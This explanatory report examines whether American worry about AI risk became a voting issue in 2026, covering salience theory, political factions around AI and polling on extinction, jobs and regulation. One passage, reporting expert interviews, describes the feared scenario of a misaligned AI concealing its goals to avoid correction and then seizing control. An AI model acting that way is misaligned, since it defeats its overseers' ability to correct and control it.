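# Can public concern about AI risk become a mainstream political issue, and does AI safety's elite image stand in the way?

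## What is the difference between being worried about AI and voting on it?

Artificial intelligence became a campaign issue in the United States in 2026. Candidates argued about it, new political committees spent heavily on it, and most Americans told pollsters that it worried them. But political scientists distinguish between concern and salience. Concern is what people express when a pollster asks whether AI worries them, while salience is the weight an issue carries in their political thinking and choices, compared with other issues. Someone can worry sincerely about AI for years without ever letting it decide their vote, because prices, abortion or keeping the other party out of office matters more to them.

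The gap between worrying about AI and voting on it is a practical problem for AI safety, the field and advocacy network that tries to prevent serious, especially catastrophic, harm from advanced AI. Its advocates want lawmakers to act on the public's worry, but lawmakers have little reason to hurry if ignoring it won't lose them votes. Opponents also say the network is a project of a few rich donors and technology insiders, so whether it has real public support has become part of the political debate.

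### An everyday case: the federal deficit

Most Americans see the federal budget deficit as a serious problem, but few treat it as a priority. In April 2026, 64 percent of adults called it a very big problem for the country, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems* (2026). When Gallup (2026) asked adults that month to name the country's most important problem in their own words, 2 percent named the deficit or the debt.

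A poll in October fell between these figures. Rowland (2026) reports in *Poll: Inflation Tops US Voter Concerns* that 13 percent of 2,527 registered voters picked the national debt and government spending when choosing three issues from a list of 21. By then the government was paying more in net interest on its debt than it spent on national defense. Karlyn Bowman, who studies public opinion at the American Enterprise Institute, told Rowland that everyone feels rising prices, while the debt is abstract and people do not think about it daily. The surveys differ in sample and wording, but the gap between 64 percent and 2 percent is far too large to be sampling error.

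The 64 percent figure probably partly reflects opinions of the president rather than worry about borrowing. In May 2024, when Joe Biden was president, 71 percent of Republicans and 35 percent of Democrats called the deficit a very big problem. In April 2026, under Donald Trump, 62 percent of Republicans and 66 percent of Democrats did.

"Worry about AI" covers both concrete concerns, such as a data center being built nearby, and catastrophic risk, meaning the possibility that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Catastrophic risk is at least as abstract as the debt.

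### Two ways of asking what matters

Pollsters usually measure an issue's importance in one of two ways. One is the most-important-problem question, which George Gallup developed in the 1930s. Its usual wording is "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Respondents answer in their own words, and an issue is counted only if they name it ahead of others. *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* (Yeager, Larson and colleagues, 2011) counted more than 450 American surveys that had used the question since 1950.

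In a rating question, respondents say how important each issue is, one at a time. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey in which registered voters rated 16 issues this way. In that survey, 84 percent called the economy very important to their vote, and 44 percent said the same of AI. Alexander Kustov and James Dennison point out on the political science site Good Authority that respondents can call every issue very important, although psychological research suggests that people can think hard about only a handful at once.

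The most-important-problem question is the stricter test, but it may not be the more accurate one. The best-known reason for doubt comes from the political scientist Christopher Wlezien, who argued in *On the Salience of Political Issues* (a 2003 working paper, published as a journal article in 2005) that the question mixes up how much an issue matters to people with how badly it is going. Someone can care a great deal about national security while seeing no current problem with it, or see a serious problem in an area they don't care much about.

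Wlezien put this in terms of a standard model of voting. Each voter *i* gives each issue *j* a weight, *b*<sub>ij</sub>, and the weights add up to 1. The weight is importance. The problem is the distance between what the voter wants, *S*<sub>ij</sub>, and what the voter is getting, *Q*<sub>j</sub>. An "important problem" is the product of the two:

*IP*<sub>ij</sub> = *b*<sub>ij</sub> × |*S*<sub>ij</sub> − *Q*<sub>j</sub>|<sup>x</sup>

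The exponent *x* sets how fast dissatisfaction grows with distance, and scholars usually take it to be 1 or 2. The most important problem is the issue with the highest product. Suppose a voter gives health care a weight of 0.5 and trade a weight of 0.1, and that health care policy is one step away from what the voter wants while trade policy is eight steps away. With *x* at 1, health care scores 0.5 and trade scores 0.8, so the voter names trade, even though each step on health care counts five times as much in that voter's judgment of a candidate. If trade policy then moves much closer to what the voter wants, the voter will name health care, even though the weights haven't changed.

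Wlezien tested the argument on Gallup's records from 1973 to 2000, using an index of leading economic indicators to track the economy and Americans' net dislike of Russia to track the threat from abroad. When the economy worsened, more people named economic problems, and mentions of everything else fell by almost exactly the same amount. Together, the two indicators accounted for about 73 percent of the variation in economic answers and about 68 percent of the variation in answers that concerned neither the economy nor foreign affairs. Changes in importance could explain at most the remaining variation, some of which is survey error.

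The share of people who name AI as a top issue may be low while prices are climbing mainly because people are worried about prices, and it could rise once inflation eases even if they care no more about AI than before.

Rewording the survey question has not solved the problem. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found that people gave strikingly similar answers whether asked about the most important "issue" or the most important "problem". They concluded that a good measure of importance "remains elusive". Johns (2010), in *Measuring issue salience in British elections*, used data from the 2005 British election to show that some respondents seem to report what tops the national agenda rather than what matters to them. People often named the campaign's prominent issues without having any special knowledge of them. Heavy news coverage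 of AI could similarly lead more people to name it without it mattering more to them.

The words "this country" and "today" in the question also steer people away from global and future dangers. In 2009 Yeager and colleagues randomly assigned about 900 adults to four versions of the question. With the traditional wording, 1 percent named global warming or the environment and 49 percent named the economy or unemployment. When asked about the most serious problem the world would face in the future if nobody acted, 25 percent named global warming or the environment and 10 percent named the economy or unemployment. In a telephone survey of about 1,000 people, the share naming global warming or the environment rose similarly, from 2 to 21 percent. In that survey, 76 percent also wanted the federal government to put a lot or a great deal of effort into such future problems.

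Like climate change, catastrophic AI risk lies mostly in the future, so the traditional question may well understate how seriously people take it. But a question that tells people to imagine a neglected future danger measures concern more than salience, because voters choose candidates with present problems in mind, such as the price of groceries.

Rating questions also seem to be a poor guide to which issues affect a person's vote. If they measured salience, the issues a person rates highly should count for more when that person picks a candidate. In *New Measures of Issue Salience*, Niemi and Bartels found no sign of this in national election surveys from 1979 and 1980, which had added new importance ratings for the purpose.

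### Issue publics

Other research found a link between importance and voting among people who care a great deal. Krosnick (1990) reported in *Government policy and citizen passion* that citizens who attach great personal importance to a policy attitude think about it often, see the candidates as further apart on it, and use it to decide whom they prefer for president. Such attitudes also resist change. Most Americans feel this way about very few issues, so the public looks like a collection of small groups, each passionate about a different issue. Political scientists call such a group an issue public, and its members may vote or organize on their issue. Ryan and Ehlinger (2023), in *Issue Publics*, trace the idea to a neglected passage in Philip Converse's essay on the belief systems of ordinary voters.

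The two lines of research conflict less than they seem to, because a national average can combine a few people whose votes depend on an issue with many who rate it "very important" but don't vote on it.

Issue publics also help explain why popular measures fail. Good Authority notes that polls show majority support for gun control and legal immigration reform, yet small, highly motivated groups of voters have repeatedly held both back. Their members turn out, write letters, protest and give money, and one party usually learns to keep them happy. AI could therefore influence a legislature without becoming most voters' top issue, provided enough people care strongly about it. It also matters which part of AI they care about.

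### The camps in AI politics

People in AI safety fear different things. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organization FAR.AI, is a set of 17 interviews with specialists conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. The most common disaster scenario was a takeover by a misaligned system, meaning a capable AI whose goals differ from those of the people running it. Such a system might hide this difference to avoid correction, then seize control because control would help it reach almost any goal. Seven interviewees accepted this scenario to some degree, and two explicitly rejected it. Others feared misuse by people, or a slower decline through instability, extreme inequality and a gradual loss of human influence. Several thought the field had been too insular, or had put people off with views that sounded weird or extreme.

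The interviewer chose the 17 interviewees partly for their range of opinions, and all of them took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. The counts show real disagreements in the field, but not how common each view is.

AI safety is one camp among several. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, a guide from the Higher Ground Institute updated just after the midterms, sorts AI politics into six:

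- **AI Safety** holds that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that the companies building the most capable systems need binding rules now, with support from both parties. Its main electoral vehicle is Public First, a political network that the AI company Anthropic and people who work there fund in large part.
- **The Tech Right** sees AI as a source of abundance and regulation as a gift to China and to established firms. It wants preemption, a federal law or order that stops states from enforcing their own AI rules. Its main vehicle is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife supply most of the money.
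- **AI Ethics** groups concentrate on harms that AI systems do now, such as discrimination and surveillance. They have influence but spend nothing on elections.
- **AI Populists** think the trouble lies in who controls AI rather than in the technology. Technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors back them, and they want to make the industry's political money toxic.
- **MAGA Populists** are Trump-aligned voters and politicians who distrust large technology companies. Many of these voters turned against data centers in 2026.
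- **Pragmatists** work on the text of bills and stay out of campaigns.

Transformer, a publication that tracks AI campaign money, labels both safety and populist committees "pro-safety", and Gage objects that this obscures the differences between them. The distinction matters when interpreting elections, because a vote against a candidate for taking technology money or welcoming a data center does not necessarily show concern about human extinction. The two camps would also be awkward allies in a campaign to make AI-industry money a political liability, since an AI company helps fund the safety network.

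### What makes a cause legitimate

A cause has political legitimacy when people accept, whether or not they agree with it, that it represents a real public and that its supporters advanced it by fair means. This idea is adapted from a theory about governments. In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, Scharpf (1998) sought to explain why people should obey collective decisions they dislike, and took two answers from Abraham Lincoln's phrases about government by the people and for the people. Decisions have *input* legitimacy when they come from the authentic preferences of the people they bind, and *output* legitimacy when they serve those people's common interest by solving problems that individuals and markets cannot.

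Schmidt (2013), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added a third criterion for legitimacy, *throughput*, which is whether the process between public input and policy output is competent, accountable, transparent and open to outsiders. Good results may make up for limited participation, but even an impeccable process will not make the public accept bad policy or having no say. A corrupt or biased process, however, discredits a policy no matter how well it works or how many people wanted it.

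Scharpf and Schmidt were writing about states and the European Union, so their terms fit an advocacy network imperfectly, but they still help separate complaints that people often conflate. The charge that nobody asked for AI safety's policies concerns input. So does the charge of astroturfing, which means presenting a paid or centrally organized campaign as a spontaneous movement of citizens, because it fakes the authentic preferences that Scharpf's argument depends on. Complaints about hidden donors or privileged access to officials concern throughput, and a favorable poll does not address them.

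Output is the hardest for AI safety to claim, because voters cannot see a catastrophe that its policies prevent. It is easier to claim for policies against present harms, because people can notice when the harm stops.

### From worry to law

To become law, public worry about AI passes through four stages: concern, salience, political pressure and policy. Each step can fail. Concern may stay widespread but shallow, as it is for the deficit. Salience may rise without producing pressure if nobody organizes it, or if the parties' positions on AI are too similar to give voters a choice. Pressure means that officials hear from people who care, through calls, protests, donations and lost seats. It can work without changing many votes, as Good Authority observes of countries where party loyalty decides most elections. Pressure can also meet opposition from a smaller and more determined group.

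Policy sometimes changes because experts persuade officials directly, or because donors fund efforts to persuade them. The issue doesn't need to be salient to voters for this to work, but this route is the most open to the charge that an elite is bypassing the public.

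## How has American opinion on AI risk shifted?

American concern about AI jumped in 2023 and has stayed high. In 2025 and 2026, more people also came to think that AI does more harm than good and will eliminate jobs. Fear of human extinction from AI fell through 2024 but rose again in 2025. By September 2026 it was well above its 2023 level among liberals but had hardly changed among conservatives.

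Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that comparable long-run data on AI opinion are rare. Two polls from the same season can differ by 20 points because their questions are worded differently, so the best guide to change is the few questions that pollsters have repeated verbatim.

### The jump in 2023

The share of U.S. adults who are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in early August 2023, and it has stayed between 50 and 52 percent in every survey since. These figures come from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), which has one of the longest series on American opinion of AI. Pew has asked national samples since November 2021 whether they are more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both.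 For the latest survey, Pew interviewed 3,488 adults on June 22–28, 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 points.

The question list from Pew Research Center (2026) shows that the wording changed once. In 2021, Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and first explained what such programs do. It dropped the explanation before the December 2022 wave, and answers moved by only a point, so the new wording can't account for the jump that came afterwards.

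The flat total since 2023 hides a swap between age groups. These are the percentages who were more concerned than excited:

| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

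Since 2023, concern has risen 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Each age group has a wider margin of error than the full sample, but the decline in the older group continued through three survey waves in a row, so it is unlikely to be a fluke.

Pew's question also misses changes in intensity. Someone who was mildly worried in 2023 and is alarmed now gives the same answer both times.

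### A harsher verdict since 2025

Opinion on whether AI does more good or harm has shifted more recently. In April 2025, 44 percent of adults told Quinnipiac University that they expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 38 percent expected the reverse. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that these shares were 55 and 34 percent in March 2026. Over the same year, the share with no opinion fell from 18 to 11 percent, so much of the increase in expected harm may have come from people who previously had no opinion.

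YouGov (2025) found a similar shift over a shorter period. The share of Americans expecting AI to affect society negatively rose from 34 percent in December 2024 to 40 percent in March 2025 and 47 percent in June 2025. The June survey covered 1,112 adult citizens from YouGov's opt-in panel, with a margin of error of about 4 points.

A third series covers a longer period but is harder to date. Research!America's *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (2026) reports Zogby Analytics surveys that asked respondents to choose between a statement that AI has tremendous potential to improve their lives and one that it poses significant risks to their quality of life "through potential job loss, loss of privacy, or abuse of data". The share choosing the risk statement rose from about 33 percent in 2020 to 49 percent in January 2026, while the share choosing the benefit statement fell from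 about 52 to 43 percent. However, the article's source note dates the first survey to August 2023. If the note is right, the change took less than two and a half years rather than more than five. Either way, the risk statement lists everyday harms, so the rise doesn't measure concern about catastrophic risk.

### How worried Americans were in 2026

In Quinnipiac's telephone survey of 1,397 adults on March 19–23, 80 percent were very or somewhat concerned about AI, and 35 percent were very or somewhat excited. These were separate questions, so some people counted in both groups. NBC News polled 1,000 registered voters from February 27 to March 3 and asked them to weigh AI's risks against its benefits. Fifty-seven percent thought the risks outweighed the benefits, and 34 percent thought the opposite (Allan Smith, 2026, *Poll: Majority of voters say risks of AI outweigh the benefits*).

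In September, 70 percent of more than 7,000 adults were more worried than excited about AI, according to KYMA's *NBC News poll reveals Americans' feelings toward AI and data centers* (2026). That is 18 points above Pew's figure from June, but it is weak evidence of a surge over the summer, because Pew offers a middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", which 37 percent of adults chose. A poll without a middle answer will find more people who are mainly worried and more who are mainly excited.

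Fewer people also take a side on AI's effect on society when a poll offers a mixed option. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) describes an October poll with the Washington Post and Ipsos in which 57 percent called AI bad for society and 42 percent called it good. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports a February survey of 5,119 adults that included a mixed option. In that survey, 40 percent expected AI to affect society negatively over 20 years, 16 percent positively, and 31 percent equally both ways. Many Americans have mixed feelings, but most of those who take a side are worried. In the October poll, 17 percent called AI "extremely" bad for society and 2 percent called it "extremely" good.

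General opinion about AI changed little during 2026. In February, 63 percent of Pew's respondents thought AI was advancing too quickly. Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reports 64 percent in an October poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research center at the University of Chicago. In September, 53 percent of Quinnipiac University Poll's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good, about the same as in March.

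### Fear of extinction

YouGov has the most useful series on extinction, which asks how concerned people are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". In April 2023, 46 percent of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned, according to YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023). That November, 43 percent of 1,989 adults were concerned. The figure fell to 36 percent in a late 2024 survey of 1,110 adults, reported by MarketingProfs, and was 37 percent in March 2025. By June 2025 it was back at 43 percent. With samples of about 1,100, that six-point rise is close to the most that sampling error alone could produce.

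Americans were no more afraid of extinction in mid-2025 than in 2023, even though they had become more negative about AI overall. That fear has since risen among liberals. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September 2026, 61 percent of liberals were concerned about AI ending humanity, up from 42 percent in 2023. Conservatives barely changed, going from 45 to 44 percent. The national figure has probably risen too, unless moderates became much less worried.

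Polls in 2026 measured concern about extinction from AI at anywhere from about a quarter of the public to nearly three-quarters. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters thought in late May and early June that AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but few ranked AI among their top issues. In the October ABC poll, 33 percent of adults saw a "high risk" of extinction. Public First, a London research firm that shares its name with the American political network, surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico on September 13–15. Seventeen percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one (Blaze News, 2026). Later that month, 73 percent told Quinnipiac they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

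These results conflict less than they seem to. People asked whether extinction is likely judge its probability, while people asked whether they are concerned also weigh how terrible it would be. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent can sensibly answer "not likely" to one pollster and "very concerned" to another. Quinnipiac's wording is even easier to agree with, because a danger can threaten human survival without ending it. Perhaps a quarter to a third of Americans think extinction is a serious probability, and a much larger group finds the idea worrying.

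When YouGov first asked, in April 2023, at least four other possible causes of human extinction concerned more Americans than AI did. People also tend to fear human misuse of AI more than AI acting alone. Quinnipiac found in September 2026 that 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents doing it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from the same month, found that most Americans worried about AI models harming people on their own, but even more worried about misuse. The public is therefore less worried about takeover by a misaligned system, which many AI safety specialists fear most, than about misuse.

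### Jobs, privacy and bills

Expectations about jobs have shifted more clearly. The share of adults telling Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years rose from 64 percent in August 2024 to 71 percent in June 2026. Among adults under 30, it rose from 61 to 73 percent. Quinnipiac found a steeper rise, from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026. Most of the change may have happened by autumn 2025, because YouGov (2026) found no significant movement between September 2025 and February 2026, when 63 percent expected fewer jobs.

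Fear for one's own job is less common and has risen less. In trend data from the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share of employed adults who were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete was 24 percent in 2023, 21 percent in 2025 and 30 percent in 2026. YouGov's comparable figure for workers was 35 percent in both July 2023 and June 2025. YouGov also found that the share of workers who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry fell from 48 percent in August 2024 to 31 percent in June 2025. Tamilla Triantoro, a business analytics professor at Quinnipiac, observed that people find it easier to predict a tougher labor market than to picture themselves losing out in it.

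Privacy may well be the most widespread worry, but pollsters have not tracked it long enough to show a trend. In Pew's February survey, 71 percent thought AI would make their personal information less secure. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 13 areas of life from two surveys that year. Privacy and data security had the worst outlook, with 69 percent expecting a negative effect, followed by children's online safety at 61 percent and jobs at 58 percent. For household utility costs, 38 percent expected a negative effect and 26 percent weren't sure. Annenberg asked about each of these only once.

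Even so, more Americans see a high risk of ordinary harms than of extinction. In the October ABC poll, 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65 percent of it eliminating many jobs, about twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction.

### Who worries most

Democrats are more worried than Republicans on most measures, and the gap is widest in the share who are most worried. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 89 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans were at least somewhat concerned, but 49 percent of Democrats and 28 percent of Republicans were very concerned. By September, 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). In the October ABC poll, 40 percent of Democrats and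 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction.

By contrast, Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* (2026) reports that 52 percent of registered voters were very or extremely concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, as were 58 percent of Republicans and 63 percent of very conservative voters. Fox interviewed voters around March 1, months before President Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax", so Republicans may have become less concerned by autumn. The wording may also help explain the difference, since losing control to machines could trouble conservatives in a way that "extinction" does not.

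Control of the White House probably explains part of the party gap, as it does with the deficit. In 2024, under Joe Biden, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats told Pew they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, under Trump, the figures were 61 percent of Republicans and 74 percent of Democrats. AI still divides the parties less than other issues do. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better than Trump in eight policy areas. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was smallest on AI regulation, at 65 points, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy.

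Results by age are less consistent. In the ABC poll, 65 percent of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53 percent of those 40 and older. In Annenberg's summer survey, 47 percent of adults under 30 expected a negative effect on the country, compared with 30 percent of those 65 and over. But concern hardly varied by generation in Quinnipiac's March survey, and Pew's table shows the oldest group still slightly more concerned than the youngest. Young adults have lost the relative optimism they had in 2021, but they are not consistently more worried than older adults.

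Women worry more about AI than men do. In Quinnipiac's survey, 44 percent of women and 32 percent of men were very concerned. NBC's March poll found some of the most negative views among women aged 18 to 49, while men over 50 were slightly positive on balance. But demographic traits predict little about any one person's concern. In Clearer Thinking's statistical model, they explained only 8 percent of the variation in concern scores. Political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern in that study, which is another reason not to exaggerate the party gap.

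People who use AI a lot think better of it. Annenberg found that 29 percent of heavy users expected AI to affect the country negatively over ten years, compared with 54 percent of people who had not used it in the past month. Using AI may not be what reassures people, since those who dislike it have reason to avoid it. People who say they know more about AI also seem more worried about it. Half of those who told Quinnipiac they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31 percent of those who said they knew hardly anything. In YouGov's late-2024 survey, 49 percent of self-described experts feared that AI would end humanity, compared with 36 percent of all adults.

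### How wording makes majorities

AI safety advocates often cite polls in which very large majorities want regulation. One example is *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the AI Policy Institute, which polls on AI to inform policymakers. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in web panels on June 10–11 and reports a margin of error of 4.2 points.

Most of its policy questions were forced choices, in which respondents see two approaches and pick one or answer "not sure". The format has a real advantage over asking whether people support a proposal, because they have to weigh it against something. But the result then depends on what that something is. Three of the institute's pairings show how much:

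- Mandatory safety standards beat no regulation by 78 to 8 percent.
- Mandatory standards beat a ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66 to 21 percent.
- The ban beat no regulation by 63 to 17 percent.

Support for a ban was thus 63 or 21 percent, depending on the alternative. An advocate could quote the higher figure accurately and still mislead, because most voters seem to want a ban only when the alternative is no rules. Support for banning local data centers similarly fell from 57 percent when the alternative was data centers without AI rules to 38 percent when it was data centers with AI rules.

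The contents of each option also matter. According to the institute, the standards option required guardrails against bioweapons and against AI evading human control, while the no-regulation option left users responsible for any illegal activity. The institute says it paired each option with its strongest objection, and some of its questions mentioned slower innovation. But leaving everything to users is far from the best case for light regulation, which the institute's report describes elsewhere as faster drug discovery, cheaper legal and medical advice, and an advantage over China.

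The highest figures came from a different format, in which respondents agreed or disagreed with single statements. In that format, 86 percent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a survey gives them, and the off-switch statement included no specific mechanism. Support was lower when the institute asked whether voters supported or opposed particular policies, ranging from 59 percent for national-security testing to 71 percent for mandatory safety testing before release.

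The institute wrote the questions itself. It points to a 2023 study in which YouGov repeated some of its questions and got similar results, but because YouGov used identical wording, the study could test only the panel, not the questions. The panel may also have problems. In the June survey, concern ranged from 41 percent among voters aged 18 to 34 to 73 percent among those 65 and over. That gap is far wider than Pew's and the reverse of the pattern in the ABC and Annenberg polls. A web panel of volunteers may attract unusual young people, and the institute's smallest age groups contain only about 200 respondents.

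Independent pollsters confirm that most Americans want more AI regulation. Quinnipiac found in September that 86 percent favored making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In Annenberg's summer survey, 68 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8 percent thought it had done too much.

Support for halting AI development is much less settled. Compared with the institute's 63 and 21 percent, the Politico poll found 48 percent in favor of a pause and 31 percent in favor of carrying on. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent preferred to slow down. People who want AI developers to be more careful will accept a halt if the survey gives them no milder option.

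### Why opinion changed

The timing of the 2023 jump points to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on November 30, 2022, and to the publicity and expert warnings that followed. Pew's December 2022 survey began less than two weeks after the release and showed almost no change. Eight months later, concern had risen 14 points. Direct experience was probably a minor cause, because Pew found that only 18 percent of adults had used ChatGPT in 2023. News coverage and conversation are more likely explanations, although no survey here separates their effects.

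Job fears are consistent with the later shift, especially among young adults. Smith's report on the NBC poll cites Stanford researchers who found a 16 percent relative decline in employment since late 2022 among workers aged 22 to 25 in the industries most exposed to generative AI. CBS News also found that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about its other effects. But that may only reflect general pessimism, and Pew's data contain a counterexample. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of 50-to-64-year-olds expecting job losses rose from 69 to 72 percent, while the share more concerned than excited about AI fell from 56 to 47 percent.

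Research!America offers the simpler explanation that people grow more worried as they learn more about AI. Its surveys show the two trends occurring together but don't measure what anyone learned. Heavy users' milder views are also some evidence against this explanation.

The warnings of September 2026 are another possible cause. Current and former Anthropic employees warned that AI could kill everyone, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. The Politico poll took place amid this news, which may have raised its figures. Yet answers to Quinnipiac's question about harm hardly changed between March and September. If the warnings had an effect, they probably raised fear of extinction in particular, perhaps mostly among liberals, who heard the president dismiss the warnings. Testing that idea would require asking the same extinction question just before and just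 after the news, ideally to the same people.

Annenberg interviewed the same 1,241 adults twice in 2026, first in February or March and again in June or July. They became slightly more optimistic about AI's effect on the country, but the change was within the margin of error. Over the same period, opposition to new data centers in their own area rose by about 12 points.

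## How much does AI weigh in people's votes?

AI was the top issue for very few American voters in 2026, though about half said it was one influence on their vote. The share of voters for whom AI mattered ranged from under 0.5 percent to 56 percent in polls that autumn, mostly because pollsters asked about it in different ways.

### From half a percent to 56 percent

The lowest figure comes from an October New York Times/Siena poll that let voters answer in their own words. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that fewer than 0.5 percent named AI or data centers as the most important issue in deciding their vote. The economy came first with 22 percent, and AI tied for 19th place. An open question with a single answer is the hardest test for a new issue, because nothing reminds people of it. Concern about AI can also be counted under older issues. A voter who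 fears being replaced by software may answer "jobs", and one who blames a data center for a high electricity bill may answer "the cost of living".

Yet when the same pollsters surveyed 1,503 likely voters in September, 61 percent opposed building data centers for AI, according to TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026).

Reuters/Ipsos also allows one answer but provides a list. It asks, "In your opinion, what is the most important problem facing the U.S. today?" In October, 3 percent of voters picked AI. In February, the questionnaire from Ipsos (2026) listed 14 problems but not AI, so anyone who had AI in mind had to choose "other". Even leading issues get modest shares in this format. In July, the most popular answer, which combined the economy, unemployment and jobs, drew 17 percent, according to Ipsos (2026).

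AI's share rises a little when voters can also name a second issue. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1,012 likely voters chose the biggest issue facing the country from a list of 16, then the second biggest. One percent put AI first and 3 percent put it second, for a total of 4 percent. The cost of living totaled 46 percent. In Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), which used the same two questions, AI again totaled 4 percent.

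Polls by Navigator Research show how much a question's format can change a single pollster's results. In May, for its *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026), Navigator asked 1,500 likely voters in competitive congressional districts which one issue Congress should make its top priority, and 1 percent chose AI. In the autumn, its figure for AI as a priority for Congress was 21 percent, up from 7 percent. A twentyfold rise in a few months is hard to believe, and a question that lets people pick several issues would explain most of the difference.

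Navigator Research's *Navigator Update* (2026) compares which of 22 issues Americans want Republicans in Washington to focus on with which they think Republicans do focus on. The share wanting a focus on inflation, health care, Social Security and Medicare, and jobs exceeded the share perceiving one by 35, 31, 22 and 20 points. Each share wanting a focus must be at least as large as its gap, so the four shares total at least 108 percent, which is possible only if people could choose more than one issue. If the 7 and 21 percent both come from this question, the format cannot explain the rise between them, and AI's salience did grow. Echelon's two surveys found no growth, but they were only a month apart.

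The figures rise again when respondents can choose more than one issue. In October, AP-NORC asked which goals should be high priorities for the next Congress. About four in ten registered voters chose new laws regulating AI, according to AP's *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*. Outlook India's *Trump Agenda Trails Cost Of Living And Iran War In Voters’ Priorities* reports that 80 percent chose lowering the cost of living and 47 percent chose reducing the deficit. An issue can score well on this kind of question without being many voters' top concern, since hardly anyone names the deficit when only one answer is allowed.

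The highest figure, 56 percent, comes from the November exit poll, which asked voters how much various factors mattered in their vote for Congress. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that in NBC's results, 23 percent called data centers "crucial" and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor.

| Poll (2026) | What voters chose or rated | Choices offered | Answers allowed | AI's share (%) |
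|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times/Siena, October | Most important issue in deciding their vote | None; own words | One | Under 0.5 |
| Navigator Research, May | The issue Congress should make its top priority | A list | One | 1 |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Most important problem facing the U.S. | A list (14 problems in February, without AI) | One | 3 |
| Echelon Insights, June | Biggest and second biggest issues facing the country | 16 issues | Two | 4 |
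| Navigator, autumn | Priorities for Congress | Probably 22 issues | Probably several | 21 |
| AP-NORC, October | High priorities for the next Congress | Each goal rated | No limit | About 40 |
| Hartig (Pew), October | Issues "very important" to their vote | 16 issues, each rated | No limit | 44 |
| Exit poll, November | "Crucial" or "major" factors in their vote | Each factor rated | No limit | 56 |

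The samples also differ. For example, Navigator's May survey covered only competitive districts, while the exit poll covered people who had actually voted. These differences cannot explain the gap between 3 percent in October and 56 percent in November, but the question format can. When each person gives one answer, the shares cannot add up to more than 100 percent, so 14 issues average about 7 percent at most. With two answers, the limit is 200 percent. When people rate each issue separately, every issue could reach 100 percent.

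The exit poll's figure also depends on the cutoff. Counting only voters who called the issue "crucial" lowers it from 56 to 23 percent.

### One exit poll behind several headlines

NBC and CNN both published the figures of 23 and 33 percent, almost certainly from the same survey. SSRS (2025), a polling firm, announced in October 2025 that ABC, the Associated Press, CBS, CNN, Fox and NBC would share its new Voter Poll for that year's elections. The poll combined the networks' traditional exit poll with the AP's VoteCast survey, and covered people who voted early or by mail as well as on Election Day. Asianet Newsable's *Voters Send Sharp Warning As Economic Anxiety Shapes Outcomes* (2026) reports that SSRS also conducted the 2026 exit polls for a group of large media organizations.

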